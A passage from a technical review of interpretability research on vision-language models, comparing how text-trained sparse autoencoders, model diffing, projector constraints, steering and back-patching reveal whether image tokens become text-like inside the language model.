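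Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Kravets and colleagues report this test for their ordinary models. It would be especially informative for Llama, which gives reasonable answers using image tokens that the dictionary reconstructs with high error. The baseline should be Llama's score when every image token is replaced by an average one, because a language model can answer some questions correctly without the picture. If the reconstructions did no better than average tokens, the dictionary would be missing the visual information that Llama uses. If they preserved most of Llama's accuracy, the high error would come mainly from parts of the image tokens that don't matter for the answer.

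## What changes when the dictionary or the projector is retrained?

If a text-trained dictionary fits image tokens badly, researchers can continue training it on hidden states from the vision-language model, or train a new dictionary on images and text together. They can also keep the dictionary fixed and train the projector to produce image tokens that fit it.

| Remedy | What training changes | Existing feature labels | Model under study |
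|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the text dictionary | The dictionary | May stop fitting | Stays the same |
| Train a new dictionary | The dictionary | None | Stays the same |
| Constrain the projector | The projector | Stay usable | Becomes a new model |

Constraining the projector keeps the labels, but the findings then apply to the newly trained model, not to LLaVA or any other model already in use.

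### Continuing from a text dictionary

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted the Llama Scope dictionaries to LLaVA-MORE, which joins CLIP to a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on images. They continued training each layer's dictionary on hidden states from about 50,000 pictures with questions, allowing 50 active features per hidden state.

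They trained several versions that differ in which positions count towards the reconstruction loss. As a control, they trained one from random weights. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on held-out data.

| Starting point | Positions in the loss | Mean FVU | Range | Hidden states (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Text | 0.005 | 0.000–0.037 | 3.2 |
| Llama Scope | Image | 0.037 | 0.017–0.123 | 28.4 |
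| Llama Scope | Image and text | 0.032 | 0.013–0.123 | 31.6 |
| Random weights | Image and text | 0.050 | 0.020–0.198 | 31.6 |

After adaptation, a dictionary can reconstruct image tokens from 50 features with only about 4 percent of their variance unexplained, so image tokens are not too complex for a sparse dictionary.

The last two rows show how much the text dictionary helped, because both versions trained on the same positions. Starting from Llama Scope rather than a random initialization reduced the error by about a third, though part of that advantage may simply come from Llama Scope's earlier training. Even the random version explained 95 percent of the variance, so low error after adaptation is weak evidence that image tokens use the features of text.

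The gap between text and image positions probably looks larger than it is. The training data contain about 65 non-image positions per picture, far more than a typical VQAv2 question takes up, so much of this text is probably a fixed prompt. Any fixed text before the image has the same hidden states in every example, so it is easy to reconstruct.

A single very long vector could also dominate the text result. Suppose one in 65 text tokens has a vector 100 times longer than the others, as the first token in a prompt can. If the dictionary rebuilt that vector perfectly and returned zero for the other 64, the FVU would be only about 0.006. Naghashyar and colleagues don't mention leaving such tokens out.

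### How far the features rotate

Continuing from an existing dictionary preserves the numbering of its features, so researchers can compare feature 500 before and after. Bricken and colleagues introduced this approach, called stage-wise model diffing, for text models in 2024. The comparison uses each feature's column in the decoder:

$$c_f = \cos\big(w_f^{\text{before}},\, w_f^{\text{after}}\big)$$

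If a feature's direction changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.6. A value near 1 means the feature has hardly rotated.

When the dictionary was retrained on text positions only, its features stayed close to their original directions at every layer. When training included image positions, the features rotated strongly in the early layers and much less in the deeper ones. This suggests that representing image tokens in the early layers requires directions that the original text dictionary lacks. However, the text-only version learned from only about a ninth as many hidden states, so its features had less opportunity to rotate.

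Strong rotation undermines comparisons between old and new features. If feature 500 once responded to legal contracts and now responds to patches of grass, the two features share only a number, and the old label is wrong. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore used only the dictionaries trained on text positions for the rest of their study. Text tokens after the image can attend to it, so changes at those positions may still reflect what the model learned about using images.

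The resulting dictionaries do not solve the original problem, because the training loss excludes image positions in the versions that the research group later released (OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*). These dictionaries can help explain how the language model processes a question about a picture, but they aren't trained to fit the image tokens.

### What counts as an adapted feature

Naghashyar and colleagues called a feature adapted if its cosine was in the lowest quarter and its "visual energy", its average squared activation on prompts with pictures, exceeded a small threshold. About 5 percent of the features met both conditions.

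That percentage doesn't measure how much of the language model changed when it learned to use images. A quarter of the features always fall in the lowest quarter, however little they rotated. "Visual energy" is also a misleading name, because the researchers computed it at text positions. A feature that responds to the word "colour" in a question could pass without responding to the picture.

Some of the rotation may also come from the change in training text. Llama Scope was trained on general text, while the adapted dictionaries were trained on short questions about photographs. Naghashyar and colleagues don't report a control for this. A useful one would be to adapt Llama Scope to the original Llama model on the same questions without pictures, and count only the additional rotation in LLaVA-MORE.

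Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these problems in the successor to this study, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They extended the method, now called MMDiff, to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. The adapted share was about 20 percent in PaliGemma 2 and 13 percent in InternVL. They acknowledge that visual energy can't separate the effect of the picture from that of the text. But when they changed the picture and kept the text fixed, the selected features became less active on average in every domain, so the features depend partly on the picture.

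The researchers also retrained PaliGemma 2's dictionaries at eight layers with a different random seed and data order. The average cosine between the two versions of a feature was 0.93, but about 16 percent of features fell below 0.9. The cutoff for counting a feature as adapted in this model was a cosine of 0.881 with the original dictionary, so whether some features near the cutoff count could depend on chance. The ten spatial features they focus on were more stable, averaging 0.98.

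### Removing the adapted features

To find features for spatial reasoning, both studies selected adapted features that were active more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind". They then replaced the questions with neutral prompts and kept the features that still responded. One of these prompts was "Describe the positions of objects in the image", which is also about space, so a feature that responds to spatial language could pass this filter.

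The researchers then removed each feature's direction *v*, scaled to length 1, from the hidden states *y* at text positions:

$$y' = y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing a single feature lowered accuracy on VSR, which tests whether statements such as "the cat is under the table" match a picture. Each feature was tested on the VSR examples related to what it responds to most. Averaged over the listed features, accuracy fell by 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL. Scores on general question answering changed by at most 1.5 points.

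Batra and colleagues also tested which parts of the selection procedure mattered. These are the average changes in accuracy for PaliGemma 2:

| Features removed | Spatial test (points) | General questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, and pass the neutral-prompt filter | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, and adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
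| Meet all conditions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing features chosen only because they were more active on spatial questions damaged the model in general, while removing those chosen by the full procedure mainly affected spatial questions. The test with random features showed that the intervention itself does little harm.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The −12.3 is an average over the paper's top ten features, ranked by how much they reduce accuracy. If the researchers chose those ten for their large effects but chose the features in the other rows differently, the comparison favours the full procedure. Selecting the top features can make a large difference. In a similar experiment on unsafe responses, the top six features reduced the attack success rate by 18 to 28 points, while the average reduction over all 1,061 candidates was 9.7 points.

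The same concern applies to a comparison with a dictionary trained from random weights on LLaVA-MORE. Removing its ten highest-ranked spatial features had almost no effect, while removing the MMDiff features lowered the score by 10.1 points. But the features were ranked by how much more often they were active on spatial questions, and the top ten all came from one early layer and were active on every VSR example. A better ranking might have found useful features in the same dictionary.

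The same ten control figures for LLaVA-MORE appear in both papers' full results, but with different descriptions, at least one of which must be wrong. Naghashyar and colleagues say the figures show the effect of removing random features from the same layer, while Batra and colleagues say they show how removing the spatial feature affects statements about non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "contains".

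Batra and colleagues argue that PaliGemma 2 largely acquired its spatial features through multimodal training. When they removed the same ten directions from a checkpoint saved before instruction tuning, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on average. But that checkpoint could already process images, so the comparison isolates only the last stage of training. It may also have been worse at yes-or-no questions, in which case it had less accuracy to lose.

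### Training a new dictionary on images and text

A dictionary trained from scratch on both text and image tokens doesn't have to preserve the features of text, so it can include image positions without numbering problems. *Line of Sight* trained such a dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which joins CLIP to a fine-tuned Vicuna-7B. The researchers first used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to look for directions they could define without a dictionary.

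They averaged the image tokens of each picture at one layer and trained a linear classifier on the averages. It was about as accurate as classifiers trained directly on the features of self-supervised vision models. To test whether the language model used such information, they constructed a direction for changing one class into another:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \bar{h}_{\text{source}}$$

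Each term is the average image token over many pictures of one class. The researchers added multiples of *v* to every image token of a source picture and asked the model about the picture. At moderate strengths, the answers moved towards the target class but kept some of the original scene. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

At several strengths, directions taken from text steered the model no better than random directions. The researchers tried the difference between the two class names in the unembedding matrix, and the difference between the hidden states that the language model produced for those names. This result is direct evidence against the idea that image tokens in an ordinary model use the same directions as words.

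Jiang and colleagues removed objects from LLaVA-1.5's captions using directions taken from text. But removal is an easier test than replacing hay bales with pizza, which requires a direction to make the model describe something that isn't in the image.

Steering worked better in earlier layers. The researchers also set all image tokens to zero after a given layer, which made the descriptions incoherent when done in early layers but had little effect after layer 12. They conclude that the model has moved the image information into text positions by then. But they measured coherence, and a model can describe the wrong picture coherently. Neo and colleagues measured correct answers in LLaVA-1.5, and their knockouts reduced accuracy most in layers 15 to 24.

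The researchers then trained SAE dictionaries at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 on 1.5 billion tokens from both image and text positions in a dataset of 1.2 million captioned pictures. Each dictionary has about 32,000 features, with an average of five active at a time.

To check whether the dictionaries contained the class directions, the researchers searched for small sets of features whose weighted sum pointed the same way as *v*. Fewer than 100 features gave a good approximation, and 20 were enough to keep most of the steering effect. Random directions were much harder to approximate.

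This search can give a feature a negative weight, which an SAE never does when it reconstructs a hidden state. A good approximation alone shows that the dictionary contains suitable directions, but not that they become active on the right pictures. A further check found that features with positive weights tended to be active on pictures of the target class, and those with negative weights on pictures of the source class.

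### How many features do images and text share?

Human raters then examined randomly chosen features from each layer. For each feature, they separately described the text and the image regions on which it was most active. If the two descriptions matched, the feature counted as multimodal. The share of multimodal features rose with depth, although the researchers conclude that the model's representations of images and text are mostly separate.

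The sample was small, apparently 25 features per layer. If half of 25 features are multimodal, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so only large differences between layers are reliable. A general rise in the share of multimodal features with depth would still fit the rotation results from LLaVA-MORE, where dictionaries for image tokens stayed closer to the text dictionary in deeper layers.

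The raters found individual neurons almost as interpretable as SAE features, which differs from the usual experience with language models. Readable features are therefore not a strong argument by themselves for training an SAE.

### Labelling the features again

A new dictionary has no labels, and an adapted one may have outdated labels. Kravets and colleagues estimate that relabelling Gemma Scope's features for Gemma 2 2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model. This is consistent with the size of the dictionaries, which have about 426,000 features in total (26 layers with 16,384 each). They also cite the computation used to train Gemma Scope, about a fifth of that used for GPT-3, but this figure covers more than 400 dictionaries. Training dictionaries for only a few layers, as *Line of Sight* did, takes far less computation.

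The labor involved is the easier problem, because researchers can automate it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a larger multimodal model to label the features of a smaller one in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. *SAE-V* (2025) also trained dictionaries on multimodal models and used the features to select training data.

Ambiguity is harder to remove. Kravets and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to pictures of dogs, which might represent dogs in general, one breed or something the dogs are doing. If the strongest examples all show terriers running, a labeller who sees only those examples can't tell which of these the feature represents. Text has the same problem, but a sentence usually states fewer things than a photograph shows.

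Naghashyar and colleagues tried to measure the quality of automatic labels. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to five examples on which a feature was most active and asked for a one-sentence description. The model then used that description to try to separate other examples that strongly activated the feature from randomly chosen ones. One feature was described as responding to the direction that objects face, and that description scored 0.8 out of 1.

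Random examples make this test fairly easy. If a feature responds only to "above", the broader description "spatial relations between objects" might also separate its examples from ordinary questions about colour or number. Examples of "below" and "beside" would make the test harder. In early results, adding attention-head heat maps raised the scores by about 0.2, which suggests that some of the ambiguity came from not knowing which part of the picture mattered.

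### Training the projector to suit the dictionary

VISTA, the method that Kravets and colleagues propose, avoids relabelling by keeping the text dictionary fixed. The vision encoder and the language model stay frozen, and a linear projector learns from the usual loss on the answer plus a reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{answer} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\|h^l - \mathrm{SAE}_l(h^l)\big\|_2^2$$

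Here $h^l$ is an image token after layer *l*, and *M* is the set of layers where the constraint applies. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five. In tests with DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, constraining more layers raised the matching rate up to a point, but constraining all of them lowered it again in the last layers. Constraining five layers kept benchmark performance closest to the ordinary model's.

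With the constraint, image tokens had about the same error and number of active features as text from the first layer onwards. The constraint also tripled the matching rate for Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2 and raised Llama's rates to about Gemma's level. The matching rate was 0.58 on sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar styles, slightly below the 0.63 on pictures like those in the training data.

The low error isn't evidence that the model naturally represents images with text features, because the projector was trained to produce it. The projector can also reduce the squared error just by making the image token vectors shorter, probably with little loss of accuracy. The matching rate is better evidence, because the loss doesn't use the labels.

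### What the constraint does to the answers

An extra constraint could make the answers worse, because it gives the projector less freedom to minimise the loss on them. The table gives the change in accuracy on GQA and POPE, in percentage points.

| Language model | CLIP: GQA | CLIP: POPE | DINOv2: GQA | DINOv2: POPE | I-JEPA: GQA | I-JEPA: POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
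| Gemma 2 9B | −5.5 | −6.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.2 | +3.0 | +10.6 | +7.5 | +4.8 | +2.1 |

Both Gemma models did worse, sometimes only slightly, while Llama improved with every encoder. With DINOv2, Llama's GQA score rose from 41.0 to 51.6 percent. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as a helpful regulariser in some larger models.

Llama's ordinary projector evidently performed far below what the same encoder and language model could achieve. This strengthens the suspicion that the bad fit with the text dictionary comes from poor training of that projector rather than from a general property of Llama.

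The constraint may have helped Llama mainly by shortening its image tokens. Training another projector with a penalty on length alone would test this. If the GQA score rose just as much, the dictionary's features would explain little of the improvement.

### Where in the picture the features become active

A label for an image token is more useful if the feature responds to what is at that position. To measure this, Kravets and colleagues took the three strongest features at each layer for 380 COCO photographs. They used a language model to select the features whose labels named a specific object in the picture, then counted how often the token that activated the feature most was inside that object's bounding box. All the models they tested were trained with VISTA.

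| Encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

The chance level depends on the size of the boxes. If they cover a fifth of the picture on average, a randomly chosen token will fall inside the right box 20 percent of the time. CLIP's score with Gemma 2 2B may therefore be no better than chance, while DINOv2's scores are clearly above chance.

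Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low scores to its training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image but does little to preserve local detail. But the same frozen encoder reached 0.642 with Gemma 2 9B. The projector handles each patch separately and can't restore spatial information that CLIP has lost, so much of that information must still be present in CLIP's output.

Neo and colleagues found similar evidence in their ablations of LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP. The information the model used to name an object was mostly in the tokens on and next to that object.

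These results are compatible because the localisation test considers only the token with the strongest activation. With CLIP, the few tokens that produce the strongest activations could be register tokens, which tend to lie in the background. If a register token activates the "cat" feature most strongly, the test counts a miss even when every token on the cat also activates it. Repeating the test without the tokens with the largest norms would show whether they cause the low score.

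### Steering as a separate test

VISTA's loss doesn't train the model to respond to edits, so steering provides evidence that the reconstruction error can't. Kravets and colleagues used the boxes in 100 COCO photographs to select the tokens on one object. They then subtracted the direction of a text feature to remove the object, or added another to replace it:

$$h' = h - 10\,v_{remove}, \qquad h' = h + 10\,v_{add}$$

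They made these edits in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama. A language model scored the new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description added details that were not in the picture, and 2 if it worked without such details. The table gives average scores without and with the VISTA constraint.

| Encoder | Language model | Removal: without | Removal: with | Replacement: without | Replacement: with |
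|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 1.46 | 0.04 | 1.49 |
| DINOv2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.02 | 1.56 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma 2 2B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| I-JEPA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| CLIP | Gemma 2 2B | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
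| CLIP | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, edits that almost always failed in the ordinary models usually worked after VISTA training. With CLIP, the constraint made steering slightly worse in Gemma 2 2B, hardly helped in Llama, and helped in Gemma 2 9B, where CLIP's localisation was also much better. A low reconstruction error is evidently not enough to make an image token editable with text features.

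Even successful removals often had side effects. In Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2, 47 of the 100 removals received full marks, but another 49 led the model to describe details that were not in the picture. For instance, after the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf.

Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA improved on the best earlier methods by 35 percent for removal and 47 percent for replacement. Those methods use SAEs trained on CLIP, and their best scores were 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. VISTA's higher scores come from models with DINOv2. With CLIP, VISTA scored below the earlier methods on both tasks in all three language models, so the comparison doesn't establish that text features steer better than visual ones.

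The comparison between ordinary and constrained models has a different weakness. The edit is always the same size, but the image tokens may differ in length, and a fixed edit changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. If VISTA made the tokens much shorter, steering would become easier even if image and text features matched no better.

To rule this out, the researchers would have to scale each edit to the token's length. *Line of Sight* tried several strengths and still couldn't steer an ordinary model with text directions, so I doubt length explains the whole difference. But that study used a different model and did not take its directions from an SAE.

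Successful replacement is also limited evidence about what the original image tokens represented. If adding "dog" to the tokens on a cat makes the model describe a dog, the language model can use that direction at image positions, but the original tokens might have represented the cat in some other way. Removal is more relevant, because subtracting "cat" should have the most effect if the token contained that feature. However, the method subtracts a fixed amount regardless of how active the feature was, so it can push the token far in the opposite direction.

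A stricter test would remove only the feature's contribution to the reconstruction and compare the result with removing an equally active feature unrelated to the object. Kravets and colleagues instead compared edits at image positions with edits at text positions, using one picture of a cat on a couch. Editing the image tokens produced a dog on the same couch, while editing the text tokens produced a dog on grass with a cat next to it. This suggests the location of the edit matters, but we can't tell how reliable the effect is from a single picture.

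## At which layer does visual information become text-like?

Studies place the answer at very different depths, partly because each tool tests a different sense of "text-like".

| Tool | Sense of "text-like" | Layers where image tokens qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Decodable through the output vocabulary | Mostly late: on average layer 25.7 of 33 in LLaVA-1.5, and around layers 24 to 30 in frozen OLMo models |
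| Text-trained SAE, Gemma 2 2B | Reconstructible by a text-trained dictionary | From around layer 18 of 26 |
| Text-trained SAE, Llama 3.1 8B | Reconstructible by a text-trained dictionary | None |
| LatentLens | Close to hidden states of text | All, starting with the projector's output |

The logit lens and LatentLens results are compatible. Krojer and colleagues applied both methods to the same models, and an image token can lie close to the hidden state of "dog" in a sentence many layers before the unembedding matrix gives "dog" a high score. The SAE results are harder to compare with the other two because they come from other models, and none of these studies applied all three tools to one model.

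### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens stores text states from eight layers, so it can also find which layer of text an image token resembles most. Krojer and colleagues recorded which layers the five nearest text states to each image token came from. Image tokens straight from the projector mostly matched text from the middle of the network, often layers 8 to 16, rather than word embeddings or text from the first layers. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap.

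With OLMo and SigLIP, the text closest to layer-0 image tokens came mostly from layer 8. From about layer 8 onwards, image tokens were closest to text from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 regardless of the image tokens' layer, and with the LLaMA3 models it also came from a single layer throughout.

Krojer and colleagues attribute the leap to the processing the vision encoder has already done. A word's hidden state needs several layers of attention to reflect the words around it, while an image token already has context when it enters the language model and, in the frozen models, changes little across layers. In the LLaMA3 and Qwen2 models, image tokens have very large norms, so each layer's update barely changes their direction. This may explain why their nearest layer never changes.

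All six publicly available models the researchers tested also showed a leap, but its size varied. In Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, layer-0 image tokens were closest to text from layer 4 of 28, well before the middle. From layer 1 onwards, image tokens matched text from their own layer.

The location of the leap is approximate because LatentLens stores no text states between layers 8 and 16. An image token that best resembled text from layer 12 would be matched to layer 8 or 16 instead.

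A shared direction could also produce the leap without any similarity in meaning. Suppose all text states at layer 2 have a large component along one axis, and all text states at layer 12 have one along another. If image tokens also have a large component along the second axis, their nearest neighbours will come from layer 12 whatever the picture shows. The picture's content would then affect only which layer-12 word is nearest. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence that a few extreme coordinates dominate the similarities, but a shared direction can be spread over many coordinates. One could test this by subtracting each layer's average text state from its text states, and the average image token from the image tokens, before searching for neighbours.

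### An early dictionary may be the wrong comparison

The leap suggests a way to reconcile LatentLens with the Gemma results. An SAE for layer 2 is trained only on text activations from layer 2, so if an image token at layer 2 resembles text from layer 12, the SAE's training data contained nothing like it.

When a dictionary trained on text is used to reconstruct image tokens, its error can fall with depth because the text states change, even if the image states don't. Suppose the word "dog" has the hidden state (1, 0) at layer 2 and (0, 1) at layer 12, while a patch showing a dog has the state (0, 1) at both layers. A dictionary trained on layer-2 text has only the first direction, so it can't reconstruct any of the image token. A dictionary trained on layer-12 text reconstructs it perfectly. The error falls from 100 percent to zero, and on a graph of error against depth, this would look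 as though the model had gradually translated the image into text.

This is an inference from separate studies, and nobody appears to have tested it. Venhoff and colleagues came close to it when they suggested that the encoder's output may suit later layers better. There are also reasons to doubt that it explains everything:

- **The depths don't match well.** Layers 8 to 16 are a quarter to a half of the way through a 32-layer model, while layer 18 is more than two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2 2B. Krojer and colleagues did not study Gemma, so its leap could end later.
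- **Llama remains unexplained.** If its image tokens resemble text from one middle layer throughout, the dictionary for that layer should fit them. Kravets and colleagues found that no layer's dictionary did. The length of the tokens or a poorly trained projector could be responsible, but the leap can't be the whole explanation.
- **A nearest neighbour can still be far away.** Because of the modality gap, even a dictionary from the right layer might rebuild only a small part of an image token.

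A direct test would pass early image tokens through SAEs from the middle layers. Gemma Scope has an SAE for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher could run image tokens from each layer through all 26 SAEs without training anything. The researcher would first have to scale the image tokens to the typical norm of text tokens at each SAE's layer.

If the inference is right, image tokens from layer 2 should fit a middle-layer dictionary better than the layer-2 dictionary, and the labels of their active features should match the image more often. Text tokens from layer 2 should show the reverse. If early image tokens fit every dictionary badly, the later layers must be changing them into something closer to text. Repeating the test with the modality gap removed would show whether the difference between layers is just a shared offset.

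### Neurons that turn image features into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for the translation of visual information into text-like form. They studied the LiMBeR model that joins BEIT, trained only on images, to GPT-J, trained only on text.

The researchers first compared the projector's outputs with GPT-J's word embeddings and took the five nearest vocabulary items for each. They then used CLIPScore, which compares an image with a text using CLIP, to measure how well these items fitted the picture. Items nearest the real image tokens scored 19.17, almost the same as those nearest random vectors (19.22), while nouns from human descriptions scored 27.89. They conclude that the translation from visual to text-like information happens inside the language model.

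They then searched GPT-J's feed-forward sublayers for the neurons responsible. For a neuron with value *Z* at an image position, and the score *y* that the model gives to the first noun of its caption, they estimated the neuron's contribution as

$$g = Z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z}$$

A neuron's estimated contribution is high when the neuron is strongly active and a small change in its activation would change the score a lot. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the hidden state, so the researchers multiplied that direction by the unembedding matrix to find which words it promotes. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the neurons with the highest estimated contributions were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

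Removing up to 6,400 of these neurons, about 1.4 percent of the total, reduced the probability of the noun by 80 percent on average. Removing as many random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Some drop was likely, because the researchers had chosen the neurons for their estimated effect on that same noun. The parts of the image where the neurons were active are better evidence that they respond to what is in the picture. In 12 categories of objects, the patches where they were most active outlined the object better than the patches where random neurons were most active.

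The result for the projector's output is less general than the conclusion drawn from it. It comes from using an embedding lens on one model, GPT-J, and Krojer and colleagues found that this lens works well with OLMo but badly with Qwen2. The lens may also work badly with GPT-J. GPT-J's image tokens could also have been close to text states from its middle layers, a similarity the embedding lens can't detect.

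The neurons are consistent with either view. A layer 5 neuron trained only on text becomes active on image patches of a horse, so those patches must already have a component in a direction that the neuron detects. The neuron then adds the connection to output words, which the logit lens measures.

### Separate regions, shared meanings

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, compared images, video and audio with text inside frozen language models of up to seven billion parameters. They averaged the tokens of each input and measured the cosine similarity between the averages. Image tokens all pointed in roughly similar directions, forming a narrow cone, and text tokens formed another. The two cones stayed apart through the whole network, so the researchers conclude that image tokens are never completely translated into text.

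When they compared individual tokens instead of averages, they found that the similarity rose with depth, especially in the middle layers, and also as the projector trained. They call this implicit alignment, because the training loss has no term for it, and attribute it mostly to the architecture of language models.

The similarity was much higher inside the layers than in the hidden states that pass between them. In a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen language model, it was about 0.15 between layers and reached 0.58 inside them, with the highest values just after attention. Part of this may be an artefact if the caption follows the image in the same input, because caption tokens and later image tokens then both attend to the image tokens before them and receive averages of much the same vectors. Processing each caption in a separate run, as LatentLens does, would avoid this.

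Shukor and Cord also found that alignment correlated with better benchmark scores and fewer hallucinations. They compared checkpoints from one training run and different versions of LLaVA-1.5. Alignment and performance both improve during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They propose that language models map different languages, computer code, images and sound into one shared space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. Their test requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to another caption:

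$$\cos\big(h(\text{image}),\,h(\text{its caption})\big) > \cos\big(h(\text{image}),\,h(\text{other caption})\big)$$

On 1,000 captioned COCO photographs, this held on average in LLaVA-7B and in Chameleon-7B, a model that learned from images and text together.

Both papers can be right, because one measures absolute similarity and the other relative similarity. If an image has a similarity of 0.15 to its own caption and 0.10 to other captions, it passes this test while remaining far from all text. Images and text could occupy separate regions in which meanings are arranged similarly. LatentLens would work in such a space, since it only ranks text states by their similarity to an image token. A dictionary trained on text might not, because it also has to reconstruct the part of the image token's state that separates the two regions.

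Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to LLaVA with four single-colour pictures. In the middle layers, the top word was the correct colour for at most a little over 20 percent of the patches. The 2,304 patches come from just four pictures, so they are far from independent, and the test covers only colour.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. They gave Chameleon a picture with two colours and replaced the hidden states of one colour's patches with the unembedding vector of a new colour minus that of the old one. The model then had to name both colours. The unedited colour served as a control, because an edit that made the new word more likely everywhere could have changed both answers. They report that their interventions reliably changed the output as expected across different kinds of input. *Line of Sight* found that directions from the unembedding matrix did not steer LLaVA-NeXT,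 but that experiment involved changing the object in a photograph, which is much harder than changing a colour.

According to Krojer and colleagues, Wybitul and colleagues (2026) optimised images to make their representations match those of text, and obtained recognisable content from the first layer onwards. This supports early alignment, because an optimiser that can change pixels freely could often have matched the text representations with meaningless noise.

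### Copying late image tokens into early layers

An image token's resemblance to text can affect the answer only if it appears early enough for later positions to use it. At each layer, text positions can take only the information that image tokens hold at that layer. If a useful description forms at layer 20 of 32, the text positions have already passed through 20 layers without it.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, argue that this delay is one reason models do worse on images than on equivalent text. They built five tasks with matching image and text versions and tested Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on them. One task was counting, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The others involved arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

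For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance. They measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. A circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{none}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{none}}}$$

The three terms are the logit differences with only the circuit intact, with every component disabled, and with the full model. If these are 4, 0 and 5, the faithfulness is 0.8. The researchers used the smallest circuits with faithfulness above 0.8. On average, these circuits contained 7 percent of the components for text and 15 percent for images.

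The circuits for images and text shared only 18 percent of their components on average, after a correction for chance. Shukor and Cord had found that images and text use largely the same weights. For each kind of input, they kept the highest-scoring weights, at least half of the total, and measured overlap as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of visual questions and 0.65 between visual questions and text. But two random selections of 70 percent of the weights would overlap by 0.54, and two random halves by 0.33. Their score also depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every input. The two findings are therefore compatible, because images and text can use many of the same weights while relying most on different components.

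Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits between the image and text versions. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer made little difference, but swapping the parts that process the image or its text equivalent caused a large drop. Some of that drop may come from the swap itself, which was cruder than the others because image patches and words don't correspond one to one. Still, the result suggests that the difficulty arises at the image positions.

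The researchers also found that image tokens aligned with the equivalent text only in later layers. To make the aligned versions available sooner, they used back-patching. The model first processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its image tokens after a late layer. They then run the prompt again and put the saved vectors in place of the image tokens at an earlier layer:

$$h_i^{\,\text{early}} \leftarrow h_i^{\,\text{late}} \qquad \text{for every image position } i$$

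The remaining layers run as usual, so the text positions can use the late image tokens from much earlier on. Averaged over tasks and models, this closed about a third of the accuracy gap between text and images. For a model that scored 90 percent on text and 75 percent on images, that would mean a gain of five points on images.

Back-patching involved no training, so the model must already have been able to use the late image tokens. But the gain may not come from their resemblance to text, because back-patching also sends the image tokens through some layers twice, and the extra processing might improve them. Back-patching text prompts the same way helps separate these explanations, because an equal gain on text would point to the extra processing.

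Back-patching can work only if late image tokens differ from early ones. Image tokens change little in models whose language model stayed frozen, but Krojer and colleagues found that they change a great deal between the first and last layers of Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, one of the three models tested here. If that change explains the gain, back-patching should help much less in the frozen models.

### Recognising something in time to recall facts about it

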